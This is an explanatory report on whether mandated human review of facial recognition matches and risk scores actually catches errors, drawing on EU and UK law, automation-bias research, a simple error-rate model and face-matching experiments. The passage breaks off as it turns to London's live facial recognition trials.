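# Does mandatory human review catch AI errors in policing, courts and public services?

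## What the rules require and how to tell whether review works

Mandated human review is a rule that a person must examine a machine's output before the state acts on it. Legislatures, ministries and police departments have written such rules for facial recognition, which police use to identify people, and for risk scores, which estimate how likely a person or family is to have a particular bad outcome, such as a new offense or an injury to a child. The reasoning behind these rules is much the same everywhere. Software makes mistakes, but a trained person with the power to reject its output can notice them, so requiring that person's approval makes it acceptable to use software that would otherwise be too dangerous. Researchers can test whether reviewers do notice the mistakes by counting the wrong outputs they stopped, the wrong outputs they approved and the right outputs they rejected.

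In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). The tool placed suspects in a low, moderate or high band for risk of reoffending, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. An officer then chose whether to charge the suspect or release them onto Checkpoint, a rehabilitation program. The officer was the person who could keep a wrong band from affecting the suspect.

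To do that, the officer had to check the band against independent evidence, meaning information about the case that comes from neither the machine nor the data it used. HART worked largely from records the police already held, so an officer who had just spoken to the suspect and learned of a new job, or of a threat against a neighbor, had independent evidence. An officer with only the band and the same records could do little more than spot a mistake in the records.

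### What each kind of system produces

A photo search begins with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a long row of numbers, and it has been trained to give similar rows for pictures of the same person. It compares the new row with the rows for all the photographs in a database, such as a force's custody pictures, and returns the closest ones as a candidate list, in order of similarity. That order is only relative, so if the unknown person isn't in the database, somebody else comes first, and a large database may well contain a close lookalike. A force can set a minimum similarity, which shortens the list but doesn't keep out such a lookalike.

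At most one person on a candidate list is the right one, so nearly every entry is wrong even when the search has gone well, and it makes little sense to count wrong entries as errors. The error to count is an analyst or detective putting forward someone from the list for investigation who isn't the person in the picture. A reviewer can therefore create an error from a good list by passing over the right face and choosing another.

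In live facial recognition, cameras film passers-by, software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find, and nearby officers get an alert when the similarity passes a threshold chosen by the force. An alert is false if the passer-by isn't the person on the watchlist. Review can correct only false alerts, because when the software misses a wanted person, there is no alert to review.

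A tiny error rate per face can still mean a large error rate per alert. Suppose 100,000 people walk past, 20 of them on the watchlist. The software picks out 18 of the 20 and raises a false alert for one in every 10,000 of the rest. Officers then receive about 28 alerts, of which about 10 are wrong. Because the reviewer sees only the alerts, more than a third of the matches they check are wrong.

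To build a risk score, statisticians take many past cases with known outcomes and fit a model to find which recorded facts, such as age at first arrest or earlier reports about a family, were associated with the bad outcome. The software then applies the model's weights to a new case to produce a probability, which agencies often convert into bands or a short numerical scale.

It is harder to say when a risk score is wrong than when a face match is wrong. If the model is sound, 70 of every 100 people with a score of 30 percent will stay out of trouble, so one person doing so doesn't make the score wrong. But an agency has to act, so it turns the score into a recommendation, such as release below some cutoff and detention above it. One can then call the recommendation wrong if a person below the cutoff reoffends, or if a person above it would not have. By that standard, even the best possible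 score produces many wrong recommendations that no reviewer could have foreseen. A reviewer can catch other errors, such as a score based on a blank field or on a conviction that belongs to a different man with the same name. Errors are also harder to identify when a judge jails a defendant, because nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

### What the rules demand

Some rules require human review outright. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is weaker. With several exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (quoted in Green 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). An agency can therefore try to avoid the article by putting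 a person into the process, and the dispute is over how much that person has to do. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the article harder to avoid when it held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) similarly advises organizations to treat a system as if it were running on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

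The GDPR covers benefit offices and child protection services. Police and prosecutors dealing with crime fall under a separate 2016 EU directive, which has a comparable rule.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it would replace the right in Article 22 with a provision that sets out when organizations may take automated decisions. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Four days later Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported that the European Parliament still had no position. The two sides must negotiate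 a final text before anything becomes law, and the current wording of Article 22 applies until then.

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on it, though awareness may not remove that tendency. These duties are meant to make good review possible, but the article contains no test of whether reviewers stop wrong outputs.

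Article 14 adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, a category that includes live facial recognition and generally police photo searches too. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But one of the two can be the person who operates the system, according to the act's recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The check also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so a national parliament can exempt the police, who are the main users of face searches.

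No agency has to comply with any of this yet. Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, law enforcement and decisions about public benefits. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market or in service by that date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that installs a face search system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied.

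Britain kept a copy of Article 22 when it left the EU and has now replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Organizations may take many such decisions as long as they tell the person, hear objections and provide human intervention on request. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive scheme that relies on safeguards. A stricter rule remains for police decisions based on sensitive data, including facial images that software processes to identify someone. If such a decision is solely automated and has significant adverse effects, it needs the person's explicit consent or a basis in law.

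The rules now depend heavily on the word "meaningful", which the British act does little to define. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision came from profiling, meaning the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. A minister may also make regulations stating that a particular kind of case does or does not meet the standard. The data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. The standard is even lower for the intelligence services, whose decisions are exempt from the rules on automation if the process includes "an opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence them, whether or not anyone uses it.

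British police can also sometimes act before a person reviews the decision. The government's guide, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, explains that police may skip the safeguards for certain limited reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an inquiry, as long as they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This later review can reverse a wrong decision but not prevent it, so a suspect may already have spent a night in a cell.

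The wording also varies within North America. Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition lets state and local agencies use the technology in some cases if high-impact decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". Under the statute, meaningful review requires a reviewer with training and the authority to alter the decision. Canada's directive on automated decision-making binds federal agencies. The 2021 version, which Green surveyed, required agencies with high-risk systems to provide for human intervention during the process and leave the final decision to a human. An official who approved every output would satisfy the final-decision requirement.

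American police departments often have their own written policies on photo searches, which treat a match as an investigative lead and not an identification. A detective may use the match to decide whom to look into, but needs independent evidence before making an arrest. On paper this is stricter than the AI Act's two-person check, since a second officer who compares the same two photographs adds another opinion but no new evidence. It is usually weaker legally, because a department can rewrite its own policy and largely polices its own compliance.

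These rules cover the reviewer's training, authority, information and place in the decision process, but none sets a share of wrong outputs that reviewers must catch. In its briefing, the EDPS uses stricter definitions, under which oversight is "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions and "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Those definitions aren't law, but oversight can be tested against them using data, and a reviewer with every formal power may fail them.

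### Automation bias

One reason a reviewer may fail is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment from the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced and inexperienced radiologists. Reading mammograms is very different from policing, but the experiment fits the definition unusually well because the radiologists had the evidence against the suggestion in the image they were assessing.

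Reviewers also approve wrong outputs for reasons that have little to do with misplaced trust. The EDPS mentions officials who fear the consequences of overruling a system that later proves correct, and officials who feel unqualified to challenge a specialized calculation. Officials who fear those consequences may see an error and approve the output anyway, and training in how the software works would not change that. A reviewer with too many cases may rubber-stamp outputs, approving them without examining them enough to detect an error.

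Agreement with a machine isn't in itself a sign of bias. The EDPS reports that Durham's officers frequently followed HART's recommendation, and it calls this a classic case of automation bias. But officers would also agree frequently if HART was usually right, or if they read the same records as HART and came to the same view. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to know what officers did when HART's risk band was wrong and they had reason to know it. When a reviewer has no independent evidence, accepting the output of a machine that is right nine times in ten may be the most sensible thing to do, but it doesn't protect anyone from the machine's errors.

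### Four rates and what they can prove

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the machine's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that reviewers override. It is the easiest figure to obtain because it requires only a log of the machine's recommendations and the official's decisions. Three other figures require knowing the correct answer in each case. The machine's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects.

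The override rate alone doesn't show whether review works. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a reviewer rejects 50. If we count both accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct outputs as errors, the total is 50 if every rejected output was wrong and 150 if every one was correct.

| | No review | Reviewer who can spot errors | Reviewer who rejects at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 5% | 5% |
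| Wrong outputs rejected | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 0 | 5 | 45 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 45% | 5% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Total errors | 100 | 60 | 140 |

The two reviewers overrode the machine equally often, but one reduced errors by two-fifths, while the other, who chose which decisions to override at random, increased them by two-fifths. An agency that reports "our staff override the system in 5 percent of cases" has therefore not shown that its safeguard works, because either reviewer could have produced that figure.

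The general condition takes a few lines of algebra. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. The wrong outputs that get past the reviewer make up a share e(1 − c) of all outputs. The correct outputs that the reviewer throws out make up (1 − e)f. So the error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without review it would have been e. Review therefore reduces errors only if (1 − e)f is smaller than ec, which rearranges to

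c/f > (1 − e)/e

If one output in ten is wrong, the right-hand side is 9, so a reviewer reduces errors only if they are more than nine times as likely to reject a given wrong output as a given correct one. The skilled reviewer in the table has a ratio of 81. The random reviewer has a ratio of 1 and would reduce errors only if the machine were wrong more than half the time. Equivalently, review reduces errors if more than half of the outputs that reviewers reject are wrong.

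As a machine becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a reviewer to improve on it. Suppose the machine's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, while the skilled reviewer's catch rate and false rejection rate stay the same. Of 1,000 outputs, 10 are now wrong. The reviewer catches 4.5 of these on average but rejects 5.5 of the 990 correct ones, which leaves 11 errors where the machine alone would have made 10. To break even, the catch rate must now be 99 times the false rejection rate, and this reviewer's is only 81 times. A real reviewer might become slower to object to a machine that is nearly always right, but that would probably lower the catch rate as well.

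So far every error has counted the same, which is seldom how anyone sees it. Arresting the wrong person is worse than dropping a sound lead. Let w be the harm from acting on a wrong output divided by the harm from rejecting a correct one. The condition becomes

c/f > (1 − e)/(we)

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held it better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer, which suggests a w of 10. With one output in ten wrong, the required ratio then drops from 9 to 0.9, and even the reviewer who draws lots passes, because the weighted harm falls from 1,000 units to 995. Discarding every output would reduce the harm further, to 900, so at that weight the agency would do better not to use the machine than to act on its outputs unreviewed. The skilled reviewer reduces the harm to 555, which is better than either alternative. Whenever the required ratio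 is below 1, the fair comparison is between review and not using the machine, because improving on no review is too easy.

Overriding a correct output can also be the worse error. If a child protection worker dismisses a high score that was correct, a child may stay in danger, and many people would think that worse than a needless visit to a family. If it is five times worse, w is one-fifth and the required ratio rises from 9 to 45. For risk scores, it is best to calculate the ratio separately for high and low outputs, because detaining a defendant with a low score and releasing one with a high score are both overrides but can cause quite different harms. The choice of w is a moral and political judgment, and none of the rules on review gives a value for it.

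The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong output fixes the problem. Often it does, as when officers let a passer-by walk on after a false alert. But when a detective running a photo search rejects one wrong candidate and turns to the next face on the list, that person may also be innocent.

The difficulty in applying the condition to a real agency is mostly in finding out which outputs were wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on the AI Act, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations of whether oversight is effective. A checklist can establish that a reviewer had training and an override button, but it can't measure the catch rate. In an experiment, researchers can plant outputs they know are wrong and count how many the reviewers reject. This gives both c and f directly,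 but in an artificial setting where participants may be more alert than on an ordinary shift. In the field, researchers have to wait to learn which outputs were wrong, and some kinds of error are more likely to be discovered than others. A wrongful arrest may come to light because the suspect had an alibi and a lawyer, while a correct match that an analyst rejected usually leaves no trace beyond an unsolved case.

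## Three views of what human review achieves

Few agencies can say how many wrong outputs their reviewers let through, so people judge mandatory human review without that figure. Legislators, police forces and some researchers consider it a real safeguard. Critics, most prominently Ben Green of the University of Michigan, think it is largely a formality that makes faulty tools acceptable. Several economists who study bail and sentencing think reviewers do overrule the tools but often make decisions worse, and they would limit who may do so.

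### Review as a safeguard

Officials deciding about individuals should treat like cases alike, but they should also respond to what is unusual about each person. Software treats like cases alike because it applies the same weights to everyone, but it handles unusual cases badly because it uses only what someone has recorded. A formula that counts missed court dates treats a defendant who was in hospital like one who ran away, whereas a judge can ask what happened. Rules on human review are meant to combine the consistency of software with the judgment of a person.

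Green, who opposes this position, collects many statements of it. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it called human oversight, along with other measures, "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks to safety and fundamental rights. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS reoffending score, acknowledged that the score could be wrong and wrote that agencies should encourage staff to override it where appropriate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing as long as they used their discretion about the score in each case. Indiana's Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 2010.

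*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives the most detailed account of what a reviewer might know that a machine doesn't. It examines the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool reduces hundreds of items from government records to a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely it is that the authorities will remove a child from the home or that someone will call about the child again.

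The staff have heard the call, which plays no part in the score, and they can open the records. A caller's account of a child left alone the night before is independent evidence. The records can show a worker that the software has treated a long family history as a blank, though they are not independent evidence. Staff may also have good reasons to depart from a correct score. For example, if an investigator visited last week, a high risk of later removal doesn't settle whether to send another one today.

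A software fault produced wrong scores for a period, and staff departed from those more often than from correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a warning against full automation. Technical faults are always possible and every statistical model makes mistakes, so they want designers to help people notice and correct errors. They caution that the staff had learned to screen calls before the tool arrived, and that people hired later might be worse at reading the raw records. They also expect people to be better at noticing that software has labeled a dog a cat than at judging which children are in danger.

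Defenders of review also want somebody to answer for the decision. A defendant can appeal a judge's order, and a police chief can discipline a detective. People who expect to answer for a decision may also check it more carefully. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which accountability reduced automation bias, and they consider this finding important for elected judges.

Another argument concerns when a person intervenes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea of a "human in the loop" partly to aviation, where the operator must prevent unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where a person must authorize consequential actions. In both settings the person has to step in before the harm occurs. An appeal comes afterward and helps only people who know they can appeal and have the means to do so.

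The police version of this view rests on the rule that a face match is only a lead, which detectives must follow up before an arrest. Clare Garvie, a lawyer who has studied police use of facial recognition, told the news outlet Grid that most if not all of the policies Garvie had read state this rule clearly. On this view, a wrongful arrest shows that an officer skipped the safeguard. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a match, their chief said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation" (quoted by Green). The chief has a point, since a case in which nobody did the check can't show how well it works. But if officers often skip the check, the rule protects few people.

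### Review as a formality

Green's paper makes the fullest case against these rules. Green searched recent laws, guidance, academic work and news coverage and found 41 documents that prescribe or advise on human oversight of government algorithms. These were 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about disputed American risk scores. Green then sorted them by the kind of oversight they emphasize.

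| Form of oversight | Documents | Type of document | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | 20 laws or bills | GDPR, Article 22 |
| Insist on human discretion | 14 | 1 law, 3 guidance, 10 on risk scores | Canada's directive |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 laws or bills, 5 guidance | Washington State's facial recognition law |

Green didn't draw a representative sample, so the counts are a better guide to the kinds of rule that exist than to how common each one is. They also predate the final AI Act and Britain's 2025 act.

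Green argues that the policies have two flaws. The first is that people can't do what the policies ask. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions have the most obvious gaps. In courts and child protection, a person usually makes the final decision already, so the restrictions change nothing in the cases that cause the most public anger. Elsewhere, having an official rubber-stamp the decision may be enough to avoid the restrictions. Twelve of these laws let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision, but the person harmed by an error then has to get it corrected.

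A rule that requires reviewers to use discretion gives them real power, but Green cites a large body of research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. People are also poor at judging when to depart from that advice, so they reject good recommendations and accept bad ones. Judges in several American jurisdictions have often used their discretion to detain defendants whom a tool recommended for release.

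The policies that demand "meaningful" input don't define it precisely, but Green finds three common elements: authority to disagree, an understanding of the algorithm, and attention to all the relevant information. Judges already have authority to disagree, and in Green's reading of the evidence it hasn't improved their decisions. Explanations of how the software works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. People may still miss relevant information, because automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. A risk score can also lead people to give risk more weight relative to everything else they should consider, without noticing.

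Green thinks review fails for a deeper reason, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An agency buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

This reasoning is strongest when the reviewer and the machine have the same information. A hotline worker may be much worse than the software at weighing hundreds of records but still catch an error because of something the caller said. Green acknowledges that an evaluation in Allegheny County found staff able to override many errors, and says that how far better design could improve review is an open empirical question. The claim that people can't perform the task therefore needs to be tested separately for each task, taking into account what information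 the reviewer has.

The second flaw, according to Green, is that review makes officials and the public feel safe about tools they would otherwise question. Green says an agency that trusts a tool only if staff regularly override it should improve the tool or stop using it. Green cites *Loomis* as a prime example. The Wisconsin court worried about the accuracy of COMPAS but upheld Loomis's sentence, partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and raises the court's own concerns if it does. This is slightly too simple, because a score could properly influence some sentences without determining any of them. But Green's argument does expose a weakness in the court's reasoning, since a judge's discretion can't make an inaccurate score accurate.

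Review also moves blame onto front-line staff. The Austrian employment service promoted its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, the service called it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. After the Detroit arrest, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

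Some of Green's argument would hold even if reviewers caught every error. If a city uses accurate face recognition for surveillance that its residents consider unjust, perfect review makes the surveillance harder to oppose. Green would make agencies justify both the tool and the planned review in public before using either, rather than let algorithms run unsupervised.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims that companies make to improve their image. It advises readers to ask what effect the human has on decisions and whether any work demonstrates that effect, and to suspect humanwashing if no effect is evident. It seems reasonable to ask this of an agency, though an agency that has never measured its reviewers' effect may still have good reviewers.

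*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how review might fail in a benefits office that uses a decision-support tool called Avola. According to the public register of algorithms, caseworkers have the final say. But a caseworker who believes the software simply applies the law may see no reason to look for errors, and the office may then refuse benefits to someone entitled to them.

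Civil liberties groups go further on face searches. In a January 2024 response to a US government *Request for Comment on Law Enforcement Agencies' Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that human review often makes the results less reliable. One reason is that people trust computers. Another is that a photo search returns lookalikes, who can mislead first the analyst and then a witness who sees the same face. The analyst and the witness seem to confirm the match independently, but both are judging a face that the search chose.

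That is why Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that even officers who heed the warning and investigate further can make the error worse. The ACLU of Florida lists several possible reasons why warnings have failed, including poor training and pressure to close cases, but says it doesn't know which is responsible. The ACLU wants a federal moratorium. By its count, more than 20 jurisdictions had already stopped most or all police or government use of face recognition by early 2024. Like Green, it would object even to an accurate system, because of the surveillance such a system makes possible.

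The known wrongful arrests are good evidence that review can fail, and sometimes of how it fails. They can't establish how often review catches errors, because review failed in every one of them.

### Discretion for those who use it well

The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) report in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that the most lenient fifth of judges in New York City released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. A defendant's freedom therefore depended heavily on which judge heard the case. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) says that statistical prediction often beats expert judgment because experts have cognitive biases and their decisions contain noise, meaning that they vary when they shouldn't. If an agency adopts an algorithm to reduce these problems and then lets every judge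 overrule it, the problems can come back.

Overrides may also bring in facts that the algorithm lacks, which economists call private information. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) ask which of the two effects is larger. They argue that a person can have private information and still use it badly, whereas defenders of review usually base their case on the fact that people have it.

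Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term "override problem" for the question of when a person should depart from the algorithm. Suppose a tool recommends releasing a defendant, but the judge learns in the courtroom that the defendant has just lost a job, which the tool doesn't take into account, and orders detention. If the lost job makes flight so much more likely that the tool would have recommended detention had it included that fact, the judge has corrected an error. If it makes little difference and the tool would still have recommended release, the judge has drawn the wrong conclusion from better information. Someone watching the hearing couldn't tell which had happened, because in both cases the judge overrules the tool after learning the same fact.

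For that reason Ludwig and Mullainathan reject the idea that judges should follow the algorithm as often as possible. They say the algorithm has "longer" data, covering far more cases than any judge could remember, while the judge has "wider" data, with more facts about the case at hand. A good system would rely on each where it has the advantage, but they concede that nobody has yet worked out how to do this in general.

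Angelova and colleagues found that about 90 percent of judges in the city they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better. They conclude that no single oversight policy suits everyone. Agencies could teach other judges what the skilled ones do, constrain the least skilled, or give the algorithm the facts that skilled judges use.

The argument is strongest for bail. In the city studied, the law allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offense, so researchers can compare their decisions with what released defendants went on to do. Sentencing also involves remorse, blame and what the offender deserves. A judge who gives a high-risk offender a short sentence may be pursuing another legitimate goal, so a later offense wouldn't prove the sentence wrong. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the mistake of ignoring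 such goals "omitted payoff bias". Child protection poses a similar difficulty because the Allegheny score covers only part of what staff must consider.

Skilled reviewers are also hard to identify in practice. An agency needs many decisions by each reviewer, cases assigned more or less at random, and a way to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. A new judge has no record to assess. A defendant might also reasonably ask why their judge may not overrule the machine when another judge in the same court may.

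The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan write that many of the tools now in use are no more accurate than the judges they were meant to improve on, and that buyers often can't tell a good tool from a bad one. Green would agree with much of this, but wants the public to decide whether an agency should use a tool at all. Ludwig and Mullainathan are more hopeful about building better tools, because they think repairing an algorithm is easier than changing how people think.

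### Questions that could settle the dispute

**Can reviewers see the error?** The defenders' view depends on reviewers being able to tell wrong outputs from right ones, at least when they have independent evidence. If trained officers or caseworkers do no better than chance even with that evidence, Green and the ACLU are right that reviewers can't do the task. Large and lasting differences between reviewers would support the economists' view. Missing an error that nobody could have foreseen doesn't count against any of the three views.

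Reviewers may doubt a machine's output and still act on it. The ACLU of New Jersey, writing about a man who spent ten days in jail after a false face match, says that trust in a machine can override an officer's own doubts. Incentives may also matter. Albright, an economist who studied bail, suggests that a lenient recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. If so, judges take a greater risk when they depart from the recommendation than when they follow it, which weakens the argument that personal responsibility makes people careful. Public scrutiny may not help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection more often followed recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct.

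If reviewers approve outputs they privately doubt, that supports Green's view. Frequent overrides would count against the charge that reviewers rubber-stamp outputs. If reviewers almost never override outputs, the problem that worries the economists seldom arises.

**Are the overrides right?** If rejecting a correct output is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the defenders need most rejected outputs to be wrong. A lower share supports both Green and the economists, and choosing between their views depends on whether some reviewers are reliably good. If judges who outperformed the algorithm one year did no better than other judges the next, there would be no skilled group to trust with discretion, and the economists could argue only for narrowing everyone's discretion.

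**Would better rules help?** Agencies could give reviewers more time, or have them record an opinion before they see the AI's score. The strongest support for the defenders' view would be a change that helped reviewers catch a larger share of errors without rejecting many more correct outputs, and that still worked on ordinary shifts months later. If well-designed changes repeatedly failed, Green's doubts would look justified. The economists would expect more from restricting overrides by reviewers with poor records, but they would be wrong if this mainly blocked good overrides.

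Whether human review works may depend on what the AI system does. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that review is workable for narrow tools with a defined task that a person can oversee. But when a general-purpose system does the analysis itself, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out again, which takes the time the system was supposed to save.

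**Does the requirement lead agencies to adopt worse tools?** Green's examples show officials citing review when they defend a tool, but they don't show that the officials would have rejected the tool without review. Better evidence would be purchasing records showing that an agency skipped accuracy tests because staff would check the output, or a comparison of the tools that similar agencies bought with and without a review requirement. If the tools were equally good, Green's charge of false security would be much weaker. It would be weaker still if reviewers' complaints regularly led agencies to repair or drop bad tools, a benefit of review that catch rates don't measure. Ludwig and Mullainathan explain bad tools differently. They argue that vendors know more than buyers and that no regulator demands the kind of trials that a new medicine must pass. If they are right, abolishing the review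 requirement would not improve what agencies buy.

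## Can officers see that a face match is wrong?

People recognize friends and relatives easily, even in bad photographs, but they are much worse at telling whether two photographs show the same stranger. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports that people in laboratory tests get up to 20 percent of these comparisons wrong, even when the pictures are sharp, evenly lit and similar in pose. It also describes research in which accuracy fell under time pressure, and in which people got worse at noticing mismatches during a long session. A police officer reviewing a face match often has a poorer picture, and in live facial recognition has to decide before the person walks away.

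### Checking a candidate list

The Australian Passport Office used face recognition to find people applying for a second passport under another name. The software compared each applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders and returned a list of possible matches for an officer to check. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on this task using real passport photographs. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passports and returned the eight most similar faces. On half the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or answer that nobody on the list matched.

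The 24 passport officers, who checked about 60 such lists a day at work, were right 48.1 percent of the time. A comparison group of 48 untrained students and members of the public scored 47.6 percent, so the officers' daily practice had given them no measurable advantage. The officers did better than picking at random among the nine possible answers, which would have been right 11 percent of the time, but answering "nobody matches" every time would have scored 50 percent.

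Most of the errors behind these scores were probably failures to see the difference between two faces. The time limit doesn't explain the scores, because students in a separate experiment with no limit on each list scored between 39 and 45 percent, depending on the age of the applicants. Automation bias doesn't explain them well either, because the researchers shuffled the faces so that participants couldn't see which one the software had ranked highest. An officer who can see the software's ranking might make further errors by trusting it.

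The task is so hard because the software picks faces that look like the applicant, so the wrong candidates resemble the applicant too. In an older experiment that White and colleagues use for comparison, people looked for a young man in a set of ten photographs, all taken within minutes of the picture they had been given, and were wrong 30 percent of the time. The passport test was harder partly because people age, and an adult applicant's two pictures were taken almost ten years apart on average. But aging can't explain the errors on lists that didn't include the applicant, which were about as common as the errors on lists that did. White and colleagues conclude that software searching a huge database finds closer lookalikes than earlier researchers found by hand in small collections.

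This may also explain why participants did slightly better on applicants who were not Caucasian (52.3 percent against 48.1), although people usually find faces of another ethnicity harder to match. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had a much larger pool to search for someone who looked like a Caucasian applicant. White and colleagues offer this only as a possible reason.

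A face search returns the most similar faces it can find, so its wrong matches tend to be the people in the database who are hardest to tell apart from the person in the search photo. The software in the passport test is more than a decade old, and newer programs are far more accurate. But their remaining mistakes are probably no easier to spot, because a better program avoids obvious ones, such as matching a young man with an elderly woman.

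In a benchmark test, the passport software put the right face among its top eight about 90 percent of the time. White and colleagues estimate that once a person has to choose from the list, the accuracy of the whole system is about half the benchmark figure. Accuracy may be even lower in practice, because the applicant was on half the lists in their test, whereas by one estimate only one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. Other experiments suggest that people are worse at detecting rare cases.

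### Training and natural ability

Seven specialist examiners from the same passport office scored 69.1 percent. Their job was to compare faces in detail when colleagues suspected fraud, and some also did forensic work for the courts. They missed the right face about as often as the other groups but were much less likely to choose a wrong one. That skill is valuable in police work, where a wrong choice from a candidate list can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

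It isn't clear that training made the examiners better. The office had no formal selection process, but people who were good with faces may have chosen to stay in the specialist job. The examiners also worked alongside other specialists, discussed cases and got feedback. With only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is uncertain.

Experience alone doesn't seem to help. The passport staff's scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent and were not significantly related to how long someone had worked there. White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing staff by testing them on the task itself, which they think could bring substantial gains at little cost. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* applied this idea with a test modeled on the passport office's candidate lists, to find out which staff should check those lists. A police force could test its staff this way before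 deciding who reviews matches.

### Six trials in London

The passport test measured what people could see in two photographs. In live facial recognition, officers also have to act on what they see within moments. London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of such a system between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) watched the last six from the control room and the street, and describe them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*.

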